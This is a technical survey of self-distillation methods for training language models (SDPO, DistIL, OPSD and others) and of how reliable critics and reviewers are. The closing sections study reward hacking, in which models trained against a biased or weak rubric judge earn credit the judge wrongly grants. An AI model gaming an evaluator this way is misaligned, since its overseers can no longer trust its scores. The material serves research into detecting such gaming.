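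Here $y_{<t}$ is the attempt before position $t$, and $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$ measures how far distribution $p$ is from $q$. Stopgrad holds the self-teacher fixed during the update. Without it, the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

The gradient has a simple form. At one position, write $\pi(v)$ for the student's probability of token $v$ and $q(v)$ for the self-teacher's. Then

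$$\nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)} = \sum_v \log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}\,\nabla_\theta \pi(v) + \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi(v).$$

The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi(v) = \pi(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(v)$, lowering the loss means moving the weights along

$$\sum_v \pi(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(v).$$

This is a policy gradient in which the advantage of each token is

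$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A token has a positive advantage if the feedback makes it more likely and a negative one if the feedback makes it less likely.

In this example, the agent has tested parts 1 to 4 of the machine, got the answer "no", and is about to name the first part in its next test. The critique is "your second test repeated the first". The probabilities in the table are invented, and the last row treats all other choices as one token.

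| Next token | Without the critique | With the critique | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 |
| Part 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +1.10 |
| Anything else | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The agent wrote "part 1", which has an advantage of $\log(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$. SDPO also raises the probability of "part 5", which the agent didn't write. The tokens of the good first test have advantages near zero because the critique barely changes the probabilities the self-teacher assigns to them. By contrast, if one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, GRPO gives every token of a failed attempt an advantage of −0.38, including the tokens of the good first test.

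Rereading an attempt is much faster than generating one, so SDPO takes only a little longer per step than GRPO. To save memory, it compares probabilities for only the student's 100 most likely tokens and combines the probabilities of the rest into one figure.

Hübotter and colleagues report that SDPO scored 48.8% on programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Supervised training on correct solutions written by the self-teacher, a version of the revision route, scored 42.7% and required twice as much generation. SDPO still beat GRPO when its advantages were averaged into one number for the whole attempt, and it did better with a separate advantage for each token, so the feedback and the finer credit both contribute to the gain.

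Training eventually breaks down if the self-teacher uses the student's latest weights. The self-teacher is more stable if its weights move 1% of the way towards the student's after each update. The second prompt should also not include the failed attempt as something to read before answering. When the researchers included it, new solutions from the self-teacher produced the same output as the student's in 30% of cases, compared with 10% without it.

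In *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026), a judge, rather than a program, writes the feedback, so a trainer can improve the training signal by using a larger judge or giving it more time to reason.

### Does the log ratio measure an action's value?

SDPO's advantage has the form of hindsight credit, which compares how common an action is among successes with how common it is overall. If feedback affected the model exactly as the news "this attempt will succeed" should affect a perfect reasoner, the log ratio would be

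$$\log\frac{P(\text{success} \mid h, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid h)}.$$

A real critique may not match the formula. Suppose that "part 1" leads to the wasted test, every other choice leads to a good one, and the agent plays perfectly afterwards. The agent then succeeds half the time after the wasted test and always after a good one, so the average is 0.75 and the formula gives $\log(0.5/0.75) = -0.41$. The critique gave −1.61, because it named the mistake and this changed the model's prediction sharply. The sign is right, but the size depends more on the critique's wording than on how much the mistake lowers the chance of success.

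The log ratio can also have the wrong sign. In *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that it measures how a prediction changes when text is added to the prompt, while an action's value depends on how the outcome changes when the action does. A critique might change the style of an answer, or reveal a fact that the agent could not have known. A critic that has read the attempt also tends to describe it, so the score may partly measure how well the attempt matches the critic's description. Nguyen and colleagues suggest first checking whether correct attempts score higher than incorrect ones. In their experiments, they did on biology questions but not on competition mathematics.

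### The objection behind DistIL

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, June 2026) argues that SDPO can go wrong even if the self-teacher is better than the student. It gives two reasons, and its method, DistIL, addresses each with a separate change.

The first is that a step that lowers SDPO's loss can also lower the reward. The example has three possible actions, and the teacher gets a higher average reward than the student. The last two columns show the student after one step of size 0.1 under each loss. The steps use the natural gradient, which measures changes in the policy's probabilities rather than in its weights.

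| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | After an SDPO step | After a DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.386 | 0.410 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.552 | 0.515 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The student chooses the mediocre action nine times as often as the teacher does, so SDPO's log ratio penalizes that action heavily. Most of the probability that action loses goes to the bad action, which the student already chose half the time.

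DistIL replaces SDPO's loss with the cross-entropy

$$H(q, \pi) = -\sum_v q(v)\log\pi(v),$$

where $q$ is again the teacher and $\pi$ the student. A small natural-gradient step then moves the student straight towards the teacher. Each probability covers a tenth of the distance, and so does the average reward. In general, if the teacher's average reward is higher by $\Delta$, a step of size $\eta$ raises the student's by about $\eta\Delta$. The loss also needs only samples from the teacher, so a person or a model that doesn't reveal its probabilities could fill that role.

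This objection is more about what happens during training than about the final result. If the teacher stayed fixed and the student could copy it exactly, training with SDPO's loss would also end at the teacher's 0.325. In practice, the self-teacher changes with the student, so a temporary drop in quality could feed back into later training.

The second reason is that token-by-token matching misses the delayed effects of early decisions. An early action affects the situations the agent meets later, but SDPO's gradient treats those situations as given. For example, an agent might open the wrong file and spend the next 20 steps editing it. If the self-teacher assigns lower probability than the agent did only to the edits, SDPO corrects the edits but not the choice of file.

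DistIL adds a second term to the gradient, which charges each choice for the later losses it leads to:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta H(q_t, \pi_t) + \sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\sum_{\tau > t} H(q_\tau, \pi_\tau)\right].$$

Here $q_t$ and $\pi_t$ are the teacher's and student's predictions at position $t$. In practice, DistIL averages the later losses instead of adding them, so that long answers don't receive larger penalties.

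A two-step example shows that the second term can matter. The agent first chooses $a$, $b$ or $c$, and only $b$ earns a reward. The student and teacher both make this first choice at random, but after $a$ they disagree about the next step in a way that the student can't fully correct. Token-by-token matching doesn't change the first choice, so the average reward stays at 1/3. A gradient that counts later disagreement makes the student choose $a$ less often, and the average reward rises to 2/5.

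That result depends on where the reward is. If $a$ earned it instead, steering away from later disagreement would cut the reward from 1/3 to 1/5. Disagreement with the teacher is only a proxy for failure, so the second term helps when the two coincide.

Cross-entropy is high wherever the teacher spreads its probability over many actions, even if the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. After a good first test on the machine, many second tests are equally good, and a teacher that spreads its probability among them would make the first test look worse than it is. The proof of steady improvement doesn't resolve this problem, because it holds fixed the situations the student encounters and so leaves out the second term.

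DistIL scores slightly higher in the experiments. The table gives average accuracy over repeated attempts. The science scores cover four subjects after five hours of training. The AIME scores come from training with correct solutions as feedback, on problems that the smaller model had never solved in 512 attempts.

| Test | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
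| Science questions, Olmo3-7B | 62.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 50.3% | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 66.9% | 68.3% | 71.1% |

DistIL leads SDPO on programming by only about two problems out of 131, and it wasn't the best method in every subject. On materials science, GRPO did slightly better than DistIL with Qwen3-8B, and SDPO did with Olmo3-7B. GRPO's AIME scores are the same as the untrained model's, because groups in which every attempt fails provide no training signal.

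The evidence on delayed effects is mixed. In a materials science test, DistIL did worse when Agrawal and colleagues removed its second term. Hübotter and colleagues had earlier tried the corresponding term in SDPO and found no measurable gain. The two losses differ, so both results could be right. Both also come from tasks where the model gives a single reply to a question, with no response from an environment partway through. Neither paper trained an agent that takes hundreds of actions, where early decisions should matter more.

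## Do the gains from self-distillation carry over to new problems?

SDPO scored 48.8% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated attempts. SDPO's lead grew with model size, but SDPO did worse than GRPO on a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers take this as a sign that only a fairly capable model can recognise its own mistakes from feedback.

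The tests of SDPO also covered multiple-choice science questions and tool use, where the model writes a call to a software tool. These tasks return no written feedback, so the self-teacher received a successful attempt from the same group instead. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged 70.2% across two models and five subjects, and GRPO averaged 66.6%. Chemistry accounts for about nine-tenths of that lead, and GRPO was ahead in biology with both models. SDPO's answers were, on average, less than a third as long as GRPO's.

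### Training and testing on the same problems

The original coding experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing. Training used half of each problem's test cases, and the final score used all of them. A high score therefore showed that a program could handle new inputs, but not that the model could solve new problems. In March 2026, Kim, Luo and colleagues noted the overlap in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* In October 2026, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues measured its effect in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*

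Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into two equal sets, trained the model on one and tested it on both. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed over 200 training steps, averaged over four runs. The last column covers the training problems, scored with test cases that were not used in training.

| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems with new test cases |
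|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

SDPO's large gains carried over to new test cases for the same problems, but not to new problems. So the original result could be accurate and still be weak evidence of general programming skill. SDPO also produced fewer distinct programs for each training problem than GRPO did, as one would expect from a model that had memorised particular solutions.

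GRPO's gains on new problems were small, amounting to two or three more problems solved if the new set had about 65. The re-test is therefore stronger evidence that SDPO failed to generalise than that GRPO generalises well.

SDPO did learn faster. After 80 steps, when the original study compared the two methods, it led GRPO on the training problems with all three models (48.6% to 43.8% with Qwen3-8B). GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps on both Qwen models, while SDPO stayed ahead on Olmo.

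Someone who needs to solve one particular problem benefits from speed on familiar problems, and memorising that problem does no harm. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on individual programming problems so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution. SDPO needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of success. GRPO can't help before the first success.

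### From one subject to another

Adhinarta and colleagues also trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each science subject and on tool use, then tested every trained model on all five. The last two columns show the average change, in percentage points, on the four that the model had not trained on.

| Training subject | Before | SDPO, same subject | GRPO, same subject | SDPO, other subjects | GRPO, other subjects |
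|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5% | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3% | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2% | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9% | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

On the subject used for training, the two methods scored about the same on average, with SDPO clearly ahead in chemistry and GRPO in tool use. They differed on the other subjects, where SDPO did better than GRPO only after training on tool use, and then only slightly. After SDPO training on biology, the model's score on materials science fell from 59.0% to 32.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

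The score in the tool-use row also depends heavily on when training stops. After 200 steps of SDPO, the model was worse at tool use than before training. Hübotter and colleagues had reported 68.5% for the same model, but that was its best score at any point in five hours of training.

The SDPO paper's own check found little forgetting. After training on code, the model averaged 42.4% on four general tests, compared with 43.5% before training and 41.8% for GRPO. Training length may explain part of the disagreement with the re-test, since SDPO's scores there on several untrained subjects peaked early and then declined steadily.

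### Which way the update points

Self-distillation rests on the assumption that a model with extra information is a good teacher. The ideal teacher would make each successful attempt more likely by the same factor:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward for attempt $y$ at task $x$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the teacher favours success. The log ratio between this teacher and the student is $R/\beta$ minus a constant. Like a baseline, the constant has no effect on average, so a step towards the ideal teacher follows the policy gradient exactly.

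Adhinarta and colleagues tested whether real self-teachers come close to this. They calculated each method's update on the training problems and measured its cosine with the GRPO gradient on new problems. A small enough step should raise the reward on new problems if the cosine is positive and lower it if the cosine is negative.

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 | −0.167 |
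| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 | +0.013 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 | +0.062 |

SDPO's updates were nearly identical from run to run, while GRPO's varied a great deal. SDPO's updates had the low noise that self-distillation is meant to provide, but their direction did little for new problems. However, SDPO's figure for Qwen3-14B has an error of 0.112, far larger than the value itself. All the gradients also come from the start of training, and a gradient describes only a small step.

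Results for a related method, OPSD (On-Policy Self-Distillation), show that the cosine does not always predict gains on new problems. In OPSD, the teacher is given a correct solution to a mathematics problem and uses the model's long-reasoning mode, while the student has that mode off. With Qwen3-8B, OPSD's gradient pointed away from the held-out gradient, yet the student's average score on three competitions rose from 19.3% to 33.1% with long reasoning still off.

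The solution didn't cause that rise. When the teacher was given a solution to a different problem, the student scored 33.2%, and when the teacher was given no solution, the student scored 44.6%. With the teacher's long-reasoning mode off, the student scored between 19.1% and 20.4% in all three cases. The student had learned to reason at length from a teacher that did so, and in this test the teacher was better without a solution.

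### A teacher with no doubts

Giving a model the correct solution can make it a worse teacher because it no longer needs to check its reasoning. Kim and colleagues gave a reasoning model 100 mathematics problems with different amounts of help and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model read | Correct answers | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt |
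|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The problem and a solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The problem and a full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then trained the model separately on two sets of 800 correct answers. Training on answers written without help changed its AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on answers written with the full solution in view cut it to 20.2%. Every training answer was correct, so the damage came from how the answers were written. But the two sets also differed about sixfold in length, and learning to stop early may have lowered the model's score.

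Kim and colleagues tested the role of doubt more directly by penalising the ten words during ordinary GRPO training. Scores fell, though less than with SDPO. The penalty also shortened the answers, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length.

The harm also depends on how varied the problems are. When Kim and colleagues trained on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO learned quickly and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. On competition problems outside the training set, SDPO did worst when it had trained on the fewest problems, and even with 14,000 it left the model below its starting score. SDPO's success in chemistry fits this pattern, because the 2,400 chemistry questions are of only six types and the test questions closely resemble the training ones. The coding re-test was a harsh setting for SDPO because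 it trained on only half of a small benchmark, but the mathematics results suggest that more problems would not have been enough.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (July 2026) isolated the effect of giving the teacher a solution in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to match the predictions of a larger one, Qwen3-8B. The small model's average score on three mathematics competitions rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher was given only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher was also given a solution. This is the clearest evidence that the extra information caused the drop, since the student, the teacher and the training were otherwise the same.

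All five reasoning models tested got worse, by 0.8 to 6.4 points, when their self-teachers were given full solutions. The losses were smaller when the teacher was given only the final answer. They appeared at token limits of 32,000 or more. At limits of 4,000 to 8,000, the trained models did as well as before or better, because they had learned to finish sooner. Training also didn't lower Qwen3-4B's average score if its long-reasoning mode was off during training.

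Even after adjusting for length, the trained models used modestly fewer words expressing doubt. Words for checking fell by 17% per thousand tokens, and words for backtracking by only 2%. Kaur and colleagues caution that they have not established why accuracy dropped.

### Locating the mistake

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. To find a mistake, a self-teacher would have to compare the attempt with the solution, and scoring the student's tokens doesn't make it do that.

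They tested this in October on wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. One model marked the mistakes, and two others had to confirm each one. For each answer, they compared how much the extra information changed the teacher's predictions just after the first mistake, $s_{\text{error}}$, with the changes after earlier, sound sentences, $s_{\text{sound}}$:

$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{error}} - \operatorname{mean}(s_{\text{sound}})}{\operatorname{sd}(s_{\text{sound}})}.$$

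If the teacher reacted to the mistake, $Z$ would be clearly positive. The table gives the range of $Z$ across one set of puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, after subtracting the value for a randomly chosen correct sentence.

| What the teacher read | Qwen3-1.7B | Olmo-3-32B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| A correct solution | −0.17 to +0.14 | +0.09 to +0.21 |
| A critique by the same model | +0.16 to +0.25 | +0.40 to +0.54 |
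| A critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 to +0.99 | +0.76 to +1.20 |

When the teacher was given only a solution, its signal barely responded to mistakes. Averaging that signal over a whole answer did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Every critic had also been given a correct solution, so Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the teacher had enough information but never searched for the error. The rows for critiques written by the model itself are the fair test, because GPT-5.2's critiques also reflect its greater skill. These rows support the conclusion, but the effect is small for the smaller model.

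This explanation applies best to the science experiments, where SDPO's self-teacher received only a successful attempt. In coding, it can also receive an error message, which may already point to the mistake. In one example from Hübotter and colleagues, the feedback was "Don't include n", and the self-teacher disagreed with the part of the program that included it.

### Using the teacher only when every attempt fails

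*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation only when every attempt in a group fails, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. It then trains the model to match a teacher that has read the correct solution. If any attempt succeeds, it uses GRPO for the whole group. With 16 attempts per group and a success rate of $p$, the teacher is used in a fraction $(1-p)^{16}$ of groups. This is 18.5% when $p$ is 10% and 2.8% when $p$ is 20%, so the teacher's influence fades as the model improves.

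The teacher is withdrawn because its policy differs from the one that maximizes the reward. In a simplified model, adding a distillation loss with constant weight $\lambda$ to the reward loss leaves the trained policy a fraction $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the way from the reward-maximizing policy to the teacher's. If the two losses have equal weight, the trained policy ends up halfway between those policies, however long training lasts.

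On the four science subjects, I-SDPO averaged 70.3% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 65.7% for SDPO and 56.7% for GRPO. The lead over GRPO is not very informative because this GRPO baseline was weak; the same model averaged 71.1% with GRPO in the original SDPO study and 67.1% in the re-test. The lead over SDPO is more informative, although I-SDPO's physics score was 75.3% in one comparison and 67.4% in another with the same settings. Zhang and colleagues tested each model only on the subject it had trained on, so it is unclear whether I-SDPO avoids SDPO's losses outside that subject.

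Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Rebellious Student*, go further and reverse the teacher's signal on successful attempts. If the model chose a token that the teacher thought unlikely and still got the right answer, their method, RLRT, gives that token extra credit. The weight on a token $y_t$ in a successful attempt is based on

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})},$$

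where $c$ is the solution that only the teacher reads. They trained models on one collection of mathematics problems and tested them on six separate benchmarks. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 37.4% with RLRT, 31.7% with GRPO and 28.8% with a method that favours the teacher's choices instead. The order was the same with Qwen3-8B-Base. Since these were new problems, the result is good evidence that pulling a model towards an informed teacher can do harm when the model has already succeeded by itself.

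### Writing a critique first

Maniparambil and colleagues address this problem by finding the mistake in a separate step. A critic reads the attempt and a correct solution, quotes each faulty sentence and explains what is wrong with it. The self-teacher then scores the attempt using this critique instead of the solution.

The critique also brings back expressions of doubt, especially after mistakes. This shows on the logic puzzles, in the tokens where the critique changed the teacher's predictions most. The teacher's first choice became a word such as "Wait" or "But" at 23.9% of these tokens just after a mistake, compared with 7.7% after sound sentences. With a solution in the teacher's prompt, the figure was 4.9% in both places.

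In a small experiment, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct was trained on 320 puzzles about truth-tellers and liars with four to eight characters each, and tested on puzzles with nine to eleven. All the methods in the table include GRPO.

| Method | Larger puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| With a teacher that reads critiques | 56.4% |
| With a teacher that reads solutions | 56.7% |
| With both | 60.6% |
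| With both, using the model's own critiques | 59.3% |

Critiques helped, and the model's own were nearly as good as those of a stronger critic. They made each training step only 6% longer. But the teacher that read solutions helped just as much, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that its signal contains almost nothing about mistakes. It may have helped in some other way, or GRPO may have kept it from doing harm. The additional gain from combining the two teachers was about 12 of the 300 test puzzles. A larger puzzle of the same kind is also only a mild test of generalisation.

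The critic reads the solution, so its critique can also reveal the answer. In one published example, a model's critique of its own attempt ended with the correct answer. A teacher given such a critique has the answer too, so it again has no reason for doubt.

### What carries over to agents

Nearly all of this evidence, including every SDPO score above, comes from problems that the model answers in a single reply. Even in the tool-use test, the model writes a call but never sees the result. A mathematics problem also states everything needed to solve it, so there is no hidden state for the model to discover.

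In *Beyond Timestamps* (2026), adding self-distillation (OPSD) to GRPO raised agents' success from 75.0% to 81.2% on ALFWorld's household tasks, from 36.4% to 43.9% on questions that require searching, and from 63.3% to 66.4% on WebShop. Almost three-quarters of the gain on search came from one of the seven sources of questions. A version of GRPO that used written skills without self-distillation scored 80.5% on ALFWorld and the same 66.4% on WebShop. These results show that self-distillation can be added to GRPO in multi-turn tasks without obvious harm, but they don't show how much the teacher's information contributed.

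Such comparisons need repeating across models and tasks. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) has a suitable design. It uses GRPO as the baseline and includes 132 training runs on household, science, shopping and search tasks.

The single-reply results give a reason to expect self-distillation to do worse on long tasks with hidden state. Running a test on the eight-part machine serves the same purpose as writing "wait, let me check" in a mathematical argument, and a teacher that knows the answer needs neither. Suppose the agent would run a first test with probability 0.8, but the self-teacher, having read that part 6 is faulty, gives that test a probability of 0.1. SDPO then gives the test an advantage of log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08, which discourages the agent from running it. A model that stops checking its algebra may still get many answers right, but an agent that stops testing the machine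 can only guess which part is faulty.

Agents also get feedback from their environment, which a model working alone does not. If an overconfident agent runs the wrong command, it may get an error, which can prompt it to reconsider even if it no longer tends to doubt itself. However, guidance from a recorded solution may no longer fit once the agent has taken a different path. *When Privileged Guidance Misaligns* (2026) proposes matching the guidance to the agent's current state.

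The form of the feedback probably matters most. Short answers had a milder effect, so Kaur and colleagues infer that self-distillation could work for long tasks if the teacher reads little and the trainer controls where the teacher's signal applies. They point to Composer 2.5, a model from the software company Cursor, whose training inserts a short hint into the teacher's prompt. In the machine example, "your second test repeated the first" would be such a hint because it doesn't reveal the faulty part.

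## What happens when the evaluator is wrong or can be gamed?

An evaluator can report a mistake the agent didn't make, miss a real one, or reward work that satisfies it without completing the task. Suppose the agent tests parts 1 to 4 of the eight-part machine, learns that the fault isn't among them, and then sensibly tests parts 5 and 6. A critic that misreads the record might object that the second test repeated the first. If a service manual listed the machine's usual faults and the agent never opened it, a critic that reads only the agent's record can't point out the omission. And if the critic gives credit for careful-sounding explanations, training may improve the explanations without producing more repairs.

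### How often are critics wrong?

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews short programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and ranked critiques of it, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on those rankings. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, but it also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often. Critiques that made more claims tended to catch more real bugs but also to include more false ones.

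People could correct some of these errors. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some, and the edited critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer invented ones. This is an advantage of written feedback over a score such as 0.4, which contains no claim that a person could check and dispute.

Checking takes time, however. OpenAI's later reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, aims to comment only when

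$$P(\text{correct})\,S > V + P(\text{incorrect})\,F,$$

where $S$ is what a real finding saves, $V$ is the cost of checking the comment and $F$ is the further damage from a false alarm. Even if $F$ is zero, comments that are right 30% of the time are worthwhile only if a real finding saves more than 3.3 times the cost of a check. At 8%, it has to save 12.5 times as much. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which suggests that many were useful but doesn't show how many were correct.

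Reviewers tested in 2026 still made both kinds of error. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django, a web framework. All 90 passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests that the reviewers could not see. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) used a set of 1,505 code review comments as its reference. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific preprints and tested twelve reviewing systems.

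| Study | Real faults missed | False faults |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 45–78% of wrong changes accepted | 6–20% of correct changes rejected |
| *OpenCodeReview* | 71–88% of reference comments | 62–93% of comments matched no reference |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 29% by the best system | 1–9% of objections |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 19% by the best system | 3.5–23% of objections |

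The last two rows leave out the false-fault rates of two small models that found almost none of the planted errors. The *OpenCodeReview* figures probably overstate how much the reviewers invented, because a real fault missing from the reference set counts as unmatched. Some of the misses in the first row may not be real either, because a model that checked the labels judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request didn't require what the stricter test checked for.

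A reviewer with a low error rate can still raise many false objections when most work is correct. If roughly one change in six is wrong, as Shen and colleagues calculated for Django, about a third of their most accurate reviewer's rejections would be of correct changes.

A reviewer can also make sensible comments and miss the main defect. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gave reviewers code changes that had each introduced a known defect. It included only defects that a model judged detectable from the code, yet the best reviewers found about a third of them. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although model judges rated 78% of its comments useful.

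### Faults that depend on hidden facts

Reviewers can't detect some faults from a paper alone. For example, they have to know what a source contains to tell whether the paper misreports it. On the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues' system, which always fetches and reads the cited papers, found 46.7% of the planted citation errors. No other system found more than 26.7%, including a coding agent that could have fetched the papers but never did. On the machine-learning papers, three systems that weren't required to fetch anything found 58–60%, compared with 53.3% for Zubeldia and colleagues' system, probably because that literature was already in the models' training data.

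So a critic must either remember the relevant facts or look them up, and giving it the means to look them up may not be enough. The same should apply to a critic of a long task, which may have to open the log file that the agent ignored. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer that could access the whole code repository and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

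Objections about mathematics were the least reliable in the test on papers. Of these, 30% were judged false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine learning papers. Both figures depend on the mathematics checker from Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewing system, so the checker's mistakes affect them.

### Random errors and errors an agent can learn

Random mistakes in a pass/fail reward slow learning without changing its direction. Let $r$ be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If the evaluator accepts a wrong attempt with probability $f$ and rejects a correct one with probability $m$, the average reported reward is

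$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = f + (1 - f - m)\,r.$$

The first term is a constant, which a baseline removes. The second is the true reward multiplied by $1-f-m$. For the most accurate reviewer of the Django changes, $f$ was 0.45 and $m$ was 0.06, so the signal would shrink by about half and training would need roughly four times as many rollouts. If half the attempts were correct, each verdict would carry about 0.23 bits of information about correctness, instead of the 1 bit a perfect reviewer would give. For the least accurate reviewer, $1-f-m$ is 0.16 and training would need nearly 40 times as many rollouts. The loss would be smaller on ordinary attempts, because the wrong changes these reviewers saw had already passed a set of tests.

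But evaluators' mistakes are rarely random. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise and $B$ is the judge's bias towards features such as length or flattery. Noise averages out over many rollouts. Bias does not, and an agent can raise its score by producing more of whatever the judge favours. Gaming, which researchers usually call reward hacking, occurs when training raises $B$ while the true reward stays flat or falls.

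A wrong critique can do more harm than a wrong verdict because it gives specific bad advice rather than one misleading number. Suppose the agent runs the good second test and the critic wrongly objects that it repeated the first. If the objection changes the self-teacher's predictions as much as a correct critique would, SDPO penalises the good test as heavily as a real mistake. A critic that often made this error would steadily push the agent away from good tests.

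Trębacz and colleagues think over-sensitive checks are acceptable in training, where catching errors matters more than avoiding false alarms. That is reasonable for a reward, as long as correct work still scores better on average than incorrect work. It is riskier when the text of each objection also changes the model's weights.

### Gaming a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured gaming as it developed during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric, a judge model marked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same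 answers by the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated how much of the newly earned credit the panel rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credited the criterion now but not at the previous check, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members rejected it. The sums cover the criteria for all test questions.

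| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Share of new credit the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. Its error rate was much higher on credit gained during training, because training reinforces whatever earns credit, including the judge's mistakes. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of its reliability as a reward.

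The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judges credited answers that met only part of a criterion, that left a required point unstated, or that covered the right topic without making the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

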